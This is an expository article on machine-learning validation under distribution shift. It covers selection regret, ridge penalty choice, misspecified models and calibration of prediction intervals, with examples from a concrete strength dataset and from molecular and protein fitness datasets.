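# Validation Data That Resemble the Training Data When Deployment Lies Further Out: Effects on Hyperparameter Selection and Uncertainty Calibration

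## What does a validation set measure, and what does it miss when deployment lies further out?

Validation means checking a machine-learning model on examples not used to fit it. Practitioners use it to choose the model's settings and to decide how much uncertainty to attach to its predictions. They normally split the validation examples at random from the same collection as the training examples, so the two sets closely resemble each other. The inputs in deployment are often different. A hospital may apply a diagnostic model to patients from another region, a chemist may apply a model of molecular properties to a new family of compounds, and an engineer may want to predict the strength of concrete older than any specimen in the laboratory's records. In such cases validation still measures performance on familiar inputs, but how much that reveals about performance on unfamiliar ones depends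 on how the two kinds of input differ.

### Held-out loss and what it estimates

Model development usually divides the available examples into training, validation and test sets. A learning algorithm fits the model's parameters to the training data. Practitioners use the validation data to choose hyperparameters, which are settings that ordinary training does not adjust, such as a penalty strength, a learning rate or a kernel. They keep the test data for one final estimate of performance. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, reserve the word "test" for data with no role in development, so a subset that has helped to choose a hyperparameter counts as development data.

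To select hyperparameters, the practitioner trains one model per candidate setting, averages each model's loss over the validation set, and deploys the model with the lowest average. The loss is a number that grows with a prediction's error, such as the squared difference between predicted and true strength. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) points out that this procedure uses validation error mainly to rank candidates, so its absolute value hardly matters for the choice.

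Practitioners want to know a model's risk, which is its average loss over all the cases it will face in deployment. If the held-out examples come from the same distribution as those cases, the average held-out loss is an unbiased estimate of the risk of any fixed model, and its random error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples. Training loss is not an unbiased estimate, because the algorithm has already adapted the model to the training examples. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026), small networks that scored between 54 and 65 per cent on fresh examples of a digit-recognition task reached exactly 100 per cent when trained directly on the scoring examples.

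The argument for validation therefore holds only if the held-out data are separate from the training data and come from the deployment distribution. Practitioners take great care over the first condition. In-distribution validation scores a model on held-out data from the same distribution as its training data, so it meets the second condition only if deployment shares that distribution.

### Young concrete, old concrete

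*Concrete Compressive Strength* (Yeh, 1998) is a dataset that illustrates the problem. It has 1,030 rows, and its UCI Machine Learning Repository page lists eight inputs: the quantities of seven ingredients and the specimen's age in days. The output is compressive strength in megapascals. Concrete hardens quickly at first, then more and more slowly. Engineers conventionally design to its strength at 28 days, but it keeps gaining strength after that. One British code multiplies the permissible strength by 1.10 at two months and by 1.24 at a year.

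*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) uses these rows to simulate deployment. A model learns from specimens up to 28 days old and then predicts the strength of the 281 older ones. The younger specimens represent the source, the distribution that supplied the labelled data, and the older ones represent the target, the distribution of cases in deployment. A random split of the remaining 749 rows gives a validation set that is acceptable by the usual standards but contains no specimen older than 28 days.

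Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes between source and target, but the relation of output to input stays the same. The chemistry of hardening is constant, for example, and only the specimens' ages differ. Under conditional shift, the relation itself changes. If the older specimens had cured in a drier yard and no column recorded the humidity, a given recipe at a given age would have a different strength in the target than in the source. Lawal and colleagues include a real case, in which a cheap air-quality sensor was calibrated before December and left to run through the winter. At most 1.6 per cent of the winter readings fell outside the earlier range on any single input, but cold weather and ageing had changed how the sensor's response related to the true carbon monoxide level.

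Covariate shift alone is enough to spoil the estimate. Write p(x) for the density of inputs under the source, q(x) for their density under the target, and r(x) for a given model's expected loss at input x. The validation average estimates the integral of r(x)p(x), and the deployment loss is the integral of r(x)q(x). The difference is

∫ r(x) [q(x) − p(x)] dx,

which is zero if the model does equally well everywhere and large if the target concentrates where the model does badly. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, made the point for cross-validation, the scheme that rotates the held-out role among several parts of the data: it loses its unbiasedness under covariate shift. Their example of a situation that violates the usual assumption was extrapolation beyond the training region.

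### Overlap and extrapolation

How bad the situation is depends on whether the source covers the target thinly or not at all. The relevant notion is the support of a distribution, which Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, define as the set of points whose every neighbourhood, however small, has positive probability. The density ratio

w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

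puts a number on the mismatch at each input: how much likelier that input is under the target than under the source.

Lawal and colleagues also built a gentler version of the concrete problem, in which old specimens are rare in the source but not absent. They assigned each row to the source with a probability that falls as age rises. The density ratio q(x)/p(x) then grows as exp(1.5z), where z is the logarithm of age in standard deviations, so each one-standard-deviation increase in log age multiplies the ratio by about 4.5. The ratio stays finite over the observed ages, so in principle a practitioner can correct the validation average by weighting each loss by it. A hard cut at 28 days rules out this correction. At 90 days q(x) is positive and p(x) is zero, so the ratio is unbounded, and reweighting the losses on younger specimens cannot measure the loss at 90 days.

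The ratio can also be unbounded when there is no gap between the source and the target. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, give the example of a source that is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1 and a target with density −log x on the same interval. The ratio is 4.6 at x = 0.01 and 9.2 at x = 0.0001, and it grows without bound as x approaches 0. For practical purposes, extrapolation therefore means prediction at inputs where the source has little or no mass. If one specimen in ten thousand were older than 28 days, a dataset of 749 rows would most likely contain none, and the formal overlap of the supports would be of little help.

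Extrapolation also undermines the distinction between covariate and conditional shift. Chen and Xia show that the source's relation of output to input is undefined outside the source's support. Any values there fit the source distribution equally well, so the average difference between the source and target relations can be anything. An engineer may believe, and probably should, that one law of hardening governs both young and old concrete, but that belief comes from chemistry and can't be tested on the young specimens. Chen and Xia propose a substitute measure that compares the outputs at each target input with those at nearby source inputs. It is well defined even when the supports differ, but estimating it requires labelled data from both source and target.

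### Coverage, width and two sorts of uncertainty

Many models return an interval with each prediction. Calibration is how closely this stated uncertainty matches the observed frequency of errors. For intervals, the basic measure is coverage, the share of true values that fall inside. *UQ-SHRED* (2026), a paper on reconstructing physical fields from sparse sensors, plots observed coverage against a series of nominal levels. A well-calibrated model lies on the diagonal, which means that its 95 per cent intervals contain 95 per cent of the true values.

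An interval from minus infinity to plus infinity covers every value, so coverage alone does not show whether an interval is useful. *Know When the Equation Is Wrong* (2026), a study of fitted formulas under extrapolation, reports the width of intervals beside their coverage, along with an interval score that combines the two. If the true value lies inside the interval, the score is the width. If it lies outside, the score adds a penalty of 2/α times the distance to the nearer bound, where α is the permitted share of misses. At the 95 per cent level the multiplier is 40. Lower scores are better. Suppose a specimen breaks at 48 MPa. An interval of 35 to 45 narrowly misses and scores 10 + 40 × 3 = 130, an interval of 25 to 55 scores 30, and an interval of 0 to 100, too wide to be useful, scores 100. Coverage can be 95 per cent overall but much lower among the oldest specimens, so Lawal and colleagues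 also report the coverage of the worst subgroup, which for concrete is a band of ages.

An interval has to account for both noise and uncertainty about the function. Noise, or aleatoric uncertainty, makes two specimens with the same recipe and age break at different loads. Someone with data only up to 28 days also can't be sure of the average strength at 90 days, which is uncertainty about the function, one meaning of epistemic uncertainty. For squared loss, Baygin and colleagues give the standard decomposition of expected error at an input into the variance of the noise, the squared bias of the learning procedure, and the variance of its predictions across training samples. The noise would remain even if the average were known exactly, while the bias and the variance of the predictions both concern the function. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic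 Uncertainty*, show that researchers have used each of the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for several distinct mathematical quantities, which is a reason to prefer "noise" and "uncertainty about the function."

Epistemic uncertainty is commonly defined as the part of uncertainty that goes away with more data. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a counterexample. Inputs are either 0 or 1, and all training data are at 0, where the outputs are fair coin flips. The output at 1 equals a hidden bit that has no influence on anything at 0. A million more examples at 0 would leave one full bit of uncertainty at 1, but a single example at 1 would remove it. Concrete is an easier case because its strength presumably changes smoothly with age, so the curve up to 28 days gives some indication of later strength. But this inference depends on an assumption about smoothness.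 Another thousand 28-day specimens would make the estimate of average strength at 28 days more precise and do little for the estimate at a year.

### Three failures that need separate names

People who say that validation "fails" under shift may mean any of the following.

1. **Misstated error.** The validation loss of the chosen model differs from its deployment loss.
2. **Wrong pick.** Another candidate would have had a lower deployment loss than the one with the lowest validation loss.
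3. **Understated uncertainty.** The intervals are too narrow, and coverage in deployment falls below the stated level.

How accurately a validation score estimates deployment error is separate from whether it selects the better candidate, as some invented numbers show. Suppose candidate A has a typical error of 5 MPa on young concrete and candidate B has one of 6 MPa, so the practitioner deploys A. If their errors on old concrete are 12 and 14 MPa, the validation score understated A's error by more than half, but A was still the right choice. If the errors are 14 and 12 MPa, A was the wrong choice. If they are 5 and 4 MPa, A's validation score was accurate, but A was still the wrong choice.

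A validation score depends on a model's loss r(x), while the choice between two candidates depends only on the difference between their losses. A shift that adds about the same amount to every candidate's loss therefore makes the scores inaccurate but leaves the candidates' order unchanged. Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, state that deployment can be much harder than validation without harming selection, provided that validation roughly preserves the order of the candidates. They use the term "rank transfer" for the rank correlation between the candidates' validation losses and their deployment losses, and it is the natural measure of whether wrong choices are likely.

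In practice, a validation set can misstate models' error and still lead to the right choice among them. Fregonara and colleagues describe how Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two standard image-recognition benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, by imitating the original collection process. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 per cent on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 per cent on ImageNet, mostly because the new images differed subtly from the old. The ranking of the models stayed the same, and their new accuracy was close to a linear function of their old accuracy. This is weaker evidence about extrapolation, because the new test sets were meant to reproduce the old distribution.

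Validation data can lead a practitioner to understate uncertainty even when they select the right model. In the case where A's error grows from 5 to 12 MPa and A remains the better model, suppose the errors are normally distributed around zero, with those figures as standard deviations. If the practitioner sets 95 per cent intervals from the validation errors, at about ±10 MPa, their coverage on old concrete is about 59 per cent. If the intervals had widened correctly with age, they would have kept their 95 per cent coverage, but the average validation loss would have been just as misleading. Lawal and colleagues found that real intervals mostly did not widen enough, and that coverage under extrapolation was generally far below the nominal 95 per cent.

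### Overfitting the validation set

Overfitting the validation set is a different problem that produces similar symptoms without any shift. Each validation loss is the true risk plus an error that depends on which examples are in the set. A practitioner who compares many candidates and picks the one with the lowest loss selects partly for low risk and partly for lucky error, so the winning score is too optimistic and a worse candidate may win.

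Schneider and colleagues use "overtuning" only for cases in which a configuration that had the best validation score earlier in the search had a lower true error than the final choice. Overtuning requires a gap between validation and test error, but such a gap does not always lead to it. They reanalysed seven collections of tuning runs, counting only runs in which tuning brought some measurable benefit, and found no overtuning in about 60 per cent. In about 10 per cent, overtuning was severe enough that the final choice did worse on test data than the search's starting configuration.

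Fregonara and colleagues let the selection rule see the test set itself. They trained 36,000 models on five image and language benchmarks, choosing among 30 random configurations at a time. This inflated scores on every benchmark, from around 0.1 percentage points on CIFAR-10 to 2.8 for one language model, but in 35 of 40 cases the inflation was smaller than the ordinary variation between repeated runs. The ranking of the eight architectures was identical under both selection rules on three benchmarks, and on the other two a single neighbouring pair swapped places. These results seem milder than those of Schneider and colleagues partly because they average over 30 runs and compare whole architectures, whereas Schneider and colleagues look at the configuration that a single run ends up with. Fregonara and colleagues also acknowledge that random search exploits a test set only weakly; a method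 that learns from earlier scores might inflate results more.

If a validation set grew without limit while still coming from the source, luck would average out and overfitting to the set would disappear. The misstated error, the wrong pick and the narrow intervals caused by the difference between source and target would remain, because the average would converge on the error for the source, not the target. Baygin and colleagues likewise warn that repeating a split many times steadies an estimate without changing what it estimates. An untouched test set exposes a configuration that won by luck, but if it comes from the same random split of young specimens, it contains no old concrete either. An engineer who responds to a model's poor performance at 90 days by trying fewer configurations is addressing overfitting when the problem is shift.

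## When does a shift change which hyperparameters are best?

A shift leads to a wrong choice of hyperparameters only if it changes some candidates' losses more than others'. The resulting increase in deployment loss needs a separate measure.

### Selection regret

Write L_S(k) for the expected loss of candidate k under the source and L_T(k) for its expected loss in deployment. Let v be the candidate with the lowest validation loss and d the one with the lowest deployment loss. Selection regret is

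L_T(v) − L_T(d),

the deployment loss of the chosen candidate minus the lowest deployment loss among all the candidates. It is never negative. It leaves out whatever loss the best candidate would have suffered anyway, since no choice among these candidates could have avoided that part.

Suppose the validation set is so large that luck plays no role. Then L_S(v) is no greater than L_S(d), and it follows that

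L_T(v) − L_T(d) ≤ [L_T(v) − L_S(v)] − [L_T(d) − L_S(d)].

Each bracket is the amount that the shift adds to one candidate's loss, so the regret is zero if the shift adds the same amount to all of them. The regret is also zero if the shift doubles every loss, because the order stays the same. More generally, the regret is zero whenever the candidate that was best before the shift is still best after it. Rank transfer also counts swaps among the other candidates, so it can be low when the regret is zero and high when the regret is large.

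### One feature and a correct model

Ridge regression allows an exact calculation. It fits a linear model by minimising the sum of squared errors plus a penalty, λ times the sum of squared coefficients. The hyperparameter is λ, and larger values pull the coefficients closer to zero.

Take one feature x, no intercept, and a true relation y = bx + ε, where the noise ε has variance σ². If S is the sum of x² over the training examples, the ridge estimate of b is Σxy / (S + λ), and its error is

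(Σxε − λb) / (S + λ).

The first term in the numerator is noise that leaks into the estimate, and the second is the shrinkage that the penalty causes. Averaged over the noise, the squared error of the estimate is (λ²b² + σ²S) / (S + λ)². A prediction at x is off by x times the estimate's error, so the excess risk, meaning the expected squared error over and above the noise, is

(mean of x² in the target) × (λ²b² + σ²S) / (S + λ)².

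The target's inputs appear only in the first factor, which does not depend on λ. Changing them multiplies the risk by the same amount at every λ, so the λ that minimizes the risk stays the same. The derivative of the risk with respect to λ is proportional to λb² − σ², so the best penalty for any target is σ²/b², the noise variance divided by the squared coefficient.

If the strength of concrete were exactly proportional to the logarithm of its age in days, validation on young specimens would also identify the best penalty for old ones, because the excess risk at a year would be about three times that at 28 days for every penalty.

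### Several features

With several features that are uncorrelated in both source and target, ridge estimates each coefficient separately and the excess risks add up. Let feature j have coefficient b_j, source variance s_j and target variance t_j, with all means zero and n training examples. The excess risk in the target is

Σ_j t_j (λ²b_j² + σ²n s_j) / (n s_j + λ)².

Each feature has its own best penalty, σ²/b_j², but the practitioner has to set one λ for all of them. The best λ depends on how much each feature contributes to the loss, which the target variances determine.

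Suppose n = 100, σ² = 1, the coefficients are 1 and 0.1, and the source variances are 1 and 0.01. The best penalty would be 1 for the first feature alone and 100 for the second alone. The second feature barely varies in the source, so errors in its coefficient add little to the prediction error there. Target A has variances 1 and 1, so the second feature's standard deviation is ten times what it is in the source. If the inputs are normally distributed, about three-quarters of target A's values on that feature lie more than three source standard deviations from the mean. Target B has variances 100 and 0.01, so the first feature is more spread out instead.

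| Penalty | Excess risk, source | Excess risk, target A | Excess risk, target B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0124 | 0.262 | 0.993 |
| 3 | 0.0110 | 0.078 | 1.028 |
| 10 | 0.0167 | 0.033 | 1.653 |
| 30 | 0.0593 | 0.070 | 5.917 |

A practitioner who validates on source data picks a penalty of 3. (On a continuous scale, the optimum is 2.85 for the source and exactly 10 for target A.) In target A, a penalty of 3 gives an excess risk of 0.078, while the best available penalty gives 0.033. The regret is therefore 0.045, more than half of the excess risk. The shift to target B harms predictions far more, raising the excess risk to over 90 times its source value, but the regret is slightly lower at 0.035, about 3 per cent of the excess risk. Rank transfer across the four penalties is −0.6 for target A and 0.8 for target B.

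The entries are excess risks, and noise adds 1 to each. With penalties of 3 and 10, the practitioner would see losses of about 1.011 and 1.017 in validation, and 1.078 and 1.033 in target A. The regret is small compared with the noise, which no model could remove.

The example depends on the two coefficients being unequal. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, prove that if the coefficients are random with mean zero and a common variance, the penalty that minimises the average risk does not depend on the target's inputs. In the units used here, that penalty is the noise variance divided by the average squared coefficient, as in the one-feature case. Under that assumption, tuning on source data is as good as tuning on target data. They add that the assumption may not be realistic, and it does seem unlikely to hold in a real dataset,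 where a few features often account for most of the signal.

Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, make the same assumption about the coefficients but apply ridge regression to the outputs of a network layer with fixed random weights. The best penalty is again independent of the shift when the random features vastly outnumber the examples, but it depends on the shift when there are fewer features. In that case, if the penalty is tuned on unshifted data, the deployment error rises to a peak and then falls as the number of features grows. Tuning on shifted data removes the peak.

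A third result, from Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022) in *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, concerns the worst-case error of kernel ridge regression, which applies a ridge penalty to flexible smooth functions, over all targets whose density ratio stays below a known bound. With a suitable penalty, this error shrinks at essentially the best possible rate as data accumulate. A fit that only minimises training error over the same class of functions does strictly worse, though it would not without a shift. The practitioner needs only an upper bound on the density ratio to set the penalty, but an in-distribution validation score gives no information about that bound.

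### Is the chosen penalty too small or too large?

Kouw and Loog (2016), in *On Regularization Parameter Estimation under Covariate Shift*, concluded that validation on source data underestimates the best L2 (ridge) penalty. They used a least-squares classifier, which fits a linear function to class labels coded −1 and +1. Their artificial source data had 100 points from two normally distributed classes with means −1 and 1 and variance 1. The target data had the same class means but a different variance. They searched penalties from −100 to 500 and averaged over 100 repetitions.

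| Variance of each class in the target | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty chosen on source data | 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Best penalty on target data | −24 | 5 | 102 | 207 | 296 |

The gap is very large when the target classes are wider than the source classes, and weighting the validation losses by the true density ratio closed only part of it. The gap arises because wider classes call for a gentler slope, and therefore a larger penalty. If the classes have variance V, a line through the origin with slope h has an expected squared error of 1 − 2h + h²(1 + V), which is lowest at h = 1/(1 + V). Ridge regression on n source points with penalty λ gives a slope of about n / (2n + λ), so the best penalty for the target is about n(V − 1). For n = 100, that is 100, 200 and 300 at variances of 2, 3 and 4, close to what Kouw and Loog measured.

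In this task, then, the penalty does little to restrain overfitting. It works as a dial for the slope, and the source data set the dial for the wrong classes. The formula also predicts that the error changes direction when the target classes are narrower than the source classes, and it does: at a variance of 0.5 the best penalty was negative, so the source choice was too large. (They also tried a variance of 0.1, where the average best penalty was 179 with a standard error of 137. That fits neither the formula nor a smooth trend.)

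The experiment is also limited as evidence about covariate shift because widening the classes while keeping their means makes any given input weaker evidence of its class, which changes the relation of output to input. If the inputs at a variance of 2 had changed in the same way but the source relation had stayed fixed, the best penalty would have been about 40 by the same calculation, not 100. The size of the regret also depends on the loss. At a variance of 4, the source-chosen slope has a squared error of about 1.22, against 0.80 for the best slope and 1.00 for predicting zero everywhere. But a classifier of this kind predicts the class from the sign of the line, and every positive slope through the origin gives the same signs, so the regret measured in misclassified points is zero.

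Kouw and Loog also used real heart disease data from hospitals in Cleveland, Virginia, Hungary and Switzerland. They paired each hospital as the source with each of the others as the target, for 12 pairs in total. The average penalty chosen on source data was never above 5. The best penalty on target data was much larger in ten pairs. In seven of those it was 500, the edge of the search range, so the true optimum may be larger still. In the two pairs between Virginia and Switzerland, it was negative on average, though with standard errors above 250. Kouw and Loog don't report the losses for these hospitals, so it is unclear how much the wrong penalty increased the target loss. This increase, the regret, would be small if the loss hardly changes between penalties of 5 and 500.

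A shift can call for more or less regularisation, meaning penalties and other restraints on a model. In the ridge example, target A needed a larger penalty than the source and target B a smaller one, although both lay further out. Which one a target needs depends on whether it spreads out along features with small coefficients, where heavy shrinkage helps, or along features with large coefficients, where it hurts. Patil and colleagues found the opposite trend to Kouw and Loog's in a regression that predicts the value of a handwritten digit from its image. As they removed digits from the test set to make it less like the training set, the best penalty, in their per-example units, fell from 1.03 with all digits to 0.48 without fours, 0 without fours or threes, and −0.48 without fours, threes or twos. (A negative penalty enlarges coefficients, which can help when there are more features than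 examples and the fit already shrinks them without a penalty.) The best deployed model in one protein-prediction task also used less regularisation.

### When no candidate is correct

In Kouw and Loog's task, the best penalty changed with the target even though there was a single input and no intercept. The earlier derivation seems to rule this out, but it assumed a correct model. A straight line cannot be correct for labels that are always −1 or +1, because the average label follows an S-shaped curve as the input increases. The line that best approximates the curve depends on which part of the curve the inputs cover.

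Sugiyama and colleagues call a model correctly specified if some setting of its parameters reproduces the true function exactly, and misspecified otherwise. Feng and Tian's slides on covariate shift, *Lecture 3* (2024), give a short argument for why the distinction matters. Suppose the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the observed output. At any input, the expected loss of another parameter setting minus that of the correct one is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is never negative. Since no other setting has a lower expected loss at any input, none has a lower average loss over any distribution of inputs. With unlimited data, the correct setting therefore has the lowest loss under every source and target distribution.

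Without a correct candidate, there is no such guarantee. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, define the best linear approximation as the one with the smallest mean squared distance from the true function over the target's inputs. The best approximation over the source's inputs is generally different. In the classic treatment, *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, Shimodaira (2000) showed that in large samples an ordinary unweighted fit is optimal for the target if the model is correct, but not if it is misspecified.

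One example in this literature, also used in *Robust Importance Weighting for Covariate Shift* (Lam, Li and Prusty, 2019), has the true function y = −x + x³. The source inputs are normal with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, and the target inputs are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3. The slope of the best straight line changes sign, from 0.5 over the source to −0.73 over the target.

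The same curve can be fitted with polynomials, with the degree as the hyperparameter. The table gives their excess risk when fitted to unlimited source data, on Shimodaira's target and on one further out (mean −1, standard deviation 0.3).

| Degree | Source | Target around 0 | Target around −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 10.92 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

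If the practitioner considers only degrees 0 to 2, source validation clearly favours the quadratic. On the target around 0, a constant would have been slightly better and the regret is about 0.01, but on the target around −1 the regret is more than 10. The quadratic follows the true curve well where most source inputs lie, but further left it bends upwards while the true curve falls. At x = −1.5, the true value is about −1.9 and the quadratic predicts 4.6. Only about one source input in 740 lies below −1.

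Adding the cubic to the candidates solves the problem when data are unlimited, but not always when they are scarce. Feng and Tian quote a bound on a correct model's excess risk on the target. The bound shrinks as 1/n but grows with the target's spread in directions that the source covers thinly. For the cubic, the large-sample approximation to the excess risk is 4σ²/n on the source and about 168σ²/n on the target around −1. With a noise variance of 1 and 100 examples, those are 0.04 and 1.7. The straight line is the wrong model, but its excess risk on that target is roughly 0.9, including estimation error. Validation would favour the cubic even though the straight line would do better in deployment.

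Mild misspecification may matter little under a shift. Wen, Yu and Greiner (2014), in *Robust Learning under Uncertain Test Distributions*, contrast a line fitted to a cubic, which is badly wrong over much of the range, with a line that stays within a small distance ε of a gently curving true function. In the second case, the line's excess squared error is at most ε² for any target distribution within the range, so the regret from choosing it is also at most ε². The bound covers only the range over which the line stays this close.

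Wen and colleagues also describe a check that goes back to White (1981). If a model is correct, weighted and unweighted fits converge to the same answer as data accumulate, so a persistent difference between them means the model is misspecified. An engineer could give the 28-day specimens more weight than the 3-day ones and see whether the fitted curve changes. But the check uses only young specimens, so a curve that passes may still be wrong at 90 days.

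## How often does in-distribution validation pick the wrong model in practice?

The calculations above show that a shift can change which hyperparameters are best, but not how often this happens. Measuring that on real data requires training a pool of candidate models, choosing one by validation, and scoring the whole pool on labelled deployment data to see whether a better one was available. Nagarsekar and colleagues did this in September 2026 on five chemistry and biology datasets, and the results varied greatly from task to task.

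### Forty-eight candidates per run

The Caco2 and Lipophilicity datasets cover small molecules. Caco2 records how easily compounds cross a layer of intestinal cells, and Lipophilicity records how they divide between oil and water. Amylase and Hydrophobic Core each record the fitness of thousands of protein variants, meaning how well each variant functions. GDSC2 records how strongly drugs act on cancer cells.

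For each run, Nagarsekar and colleagues drew 48 configurations of a plain feed-forward neural network, varying the learning rate, width, depth, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and dropout (switching off random units during training). Every network trained for 100 passes through the data with no early stopping, so the validation set affected only the final choice. They did 20 or 30 runs per task, each with a new pool.

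Chemists often imitate deployment with a scaffold split, which puts compounds with different core structures into different sets. In the standard version, the validation and test sets both contain scaffolds absent from training, so validation also measures performance on held-out domains. Nagarsekar and colleagues instead kept the Lipophilicity test set unchanged, pooled the training and validation compounds, and split that pool at random. The validation compounds then came from the same distribution as the training compounds, while the test scaffolds were still new. The researchers designed the study around this "mismatch" and expected validation to fail under it.

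Rank transfer under the mismatch was 0.72, near the top of the 0.44 to 0.77 range for the molecular tasks. It was far lower outside those tasks, at 0.19 on GDSC2 (where the test drugs were absent from training), 0.01 on Amylase and −0.10 on Hydrophobic Core.

The next table shows the results of choosing models by validation. Regret is the median difference in squared error between the validation choice and the best candidate, divided by the validation choice's median error. The pools exclude networks in which most hidden units had stopped responding, a problem discussed below.

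| Task and split | Validation choice was the best candidate | Validation choice beat the pool's average | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caco2, random split | 0 of 20 runs | 14 of 20 | 8% |
| Caco2, scaffold split | 2 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 8% |
| Lipophilicity, random split | 7 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 3% |
| Lipophilicity, scaffold split | 10 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 2% |
| Lipophilicity, mismatch | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 2% |
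| GDSC2, new drugs | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 7% |
| Amylase | 1 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 32% |
| Hydrophobic Core | 0 of 30 | 19 of 30 | 10% |

Validation failed to pick the candidate that performed best on the test set in 168 of 190 runs. That figure means very little, because validation also missed the best candidate in all 20 runs on the random split of Caco2, where there was no shift. When dozens of candidates perform similarly, which one ranks first is a matter of chance. The best candidate is also identified in hindsight from the test examples, so some of the regret is due to chance in the test set.

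The comparison with the pool's average is more informative because it shows whether the validation scores helped selection at all. On Lipophilicity, the validation choice almost always beat the average. On GDSC2, Amylase and Hydrophobic Core combined, it did so in 38 of 70 runs, about what chance would give. The Amylase result arguably reflects a failure of the models rather than of selection. In 18 of its 20 runs, no candidate in the table's pools did better than predicting the training average for every variant, so the right decision was to deploy none of them.

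Harder deployment data alone did not make the validation ranking of models much less reliable. Nagarsekar and colleagues also built increasingly severe shifts on the two molecular datasets, keeping validation in-distribution. On Caco2, the chosen model's loss rose from 0.35 with no shift to 0.83 under the most severe shift, while rank transfer fell only from 0.52 to 0.40. On Lipophilicity, the loss rose from 0.40 to 0.59 and rank transfer fell from 0.74 to 0.64.

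They then tried to make validation fail by moving the GDSC2 examples that every model found difficult into the deployment set and the easier ones into the validation set. Rank transfer instead rose from 0.19 to 0.83 in one run and to 0.71 in another. The candidate models all struggled with the same examples, so moving those examples didn't change how the models ranked.

### Fitter than anything in training

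Hydrophobic Core is the clearest case of a shift that changes the order of the models. The benchmark splits 24,935 protein variants at the median fitness, with the less fit half for training and the fitter half for testing. Protein engineers face much the same situation when they look for variants fitter than the known ones. The validation variants also come from the less fit half, so a low validation loss shows only that a model predicts well for less fit variants.

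(Because the benchmark splits on the output, this is not a clean covariate shift. If measurement noise could have put a variant on either side of the median, then the relation of output to input differs somewhat between the two halves.)

The model chosen by validation had a median squared error of 22.9 in deployment, against 20.6 for the best candidate and 23.0 for the pool's average, in units of the variance of fitness in the training data. This means the chosen model was typically wrong by about 4.8 training standard deviations and the best candidate by about 4.5. Predicting the training average for every variant gives an error of 5.5 standard deviations. The regret was consistent, but most of the error came from extrapolating beyond the training data, since a perfect choice would have removed only a tenth of the squared error and still predicted the new variants' fitness badly.

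The best candidate typically had twice the learning rate and four times the width of the one chosen by validation. Its dropout rate was about 0.2 lower, within a range of 0 to 0.5, and its weight decay was slightly lower. A plausible explanation is that constraining the network keeps its predictions near the fitness range of its training data, which helps on validation data from that range but hurts when every true value lies above it.

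The rule of always deploying the smallest network in the pool has no merit of its own, yet it beat the validation choice in 18 runs, lost in 2 and tied in 10. It did better because the smallest network's learning rate, dropout and weight decay were effectively random, and random values turned out to be closer to the best ones than the values with good validation scores were. Network size does not explain the result, since the best candidates were wide and the validation choice was typically as narrow as the smallest network.

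Increasing the number of configurations from 8 to 48 lowered the deployment loss on tasks where the ranking transferred, but not on Hydrophobic Core. Two search algorithms that use earlier validation scores to propose new configurations did no better than random search, with median losses of 23.3 and 23.1 compared with 22.8.

### Curvature instead of validation

Some property of the trained network might identify the best candidate when the validation data can't. Researchers have long associated good generalisation with flat minima, which are solutions where small changes to the weights barely raise the training loss. This flatness can be measured with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Its largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most sharply. Nagarsekar and colleagues tested that eigenvalue as a selection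 rule. They also tested a proxy that takes less compute, essentially the average squared output of the hidden units, which they motivated by a bound on the curvature of the final layer. They hypothesised that such measures would become more useful as rank transfer deteriorated.

Choosing the network with the smallest top eigenvalue did worse than choosing by validation in 27 of 30 runs on Hydrophobic Core, with a median error of 25.3, and in 17 of 20 runs under the Lipophilicity mismatch. The proxy did about as well as validation on both tasks. Combining the proxy's ranking with the validation ranking helped very slightly under the mismatch, where validation already worked. On Hydrophobic Core, the combination did worse than validation alone in 20 runs and better in 5.

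On most tasks, the proxy correlated with the generalisation gap, which is the amount by which deployment loss exceeds training loss. Part of the problem is that a model with a smaller gap can still have a higher deployment loss if its training loss is high enough. For example, a network with a training loss of 0.5 and a gap of 0.1 has a deployment loss of 0.6, while a network with a training loss of 0.2 and a gap of 0.3 has a deployment loss of 0.5.

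The relation between curvature and performance can also change sign. With the architecture fixed, Nagarsekar and colleagues found that the correlation between the top eigenvalue and deployment loss was −0.05 under the mismatch and −0.76 on Hydrophobic Core, where sharper minima therefore did better. A practitioner who knew this in advance could reverse the rule, but finding this out requires labelled deployment data, which would make curvature unnecessary.

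On amylase, the proxy chose networks that had collapsed, even though its choice had a lower deployment loss than the validation choice in all 20 runs, by a median of 1.39. The networks used ReLU hidden units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. A unit that outputs zero for every example is called dead. In the median chosen network, 99.8 per cent of the hidden units were dead, and in 14 of the 20 runs the predictions were exactly constant. Because the proxy measures activity, a dead network gets the best possible score.

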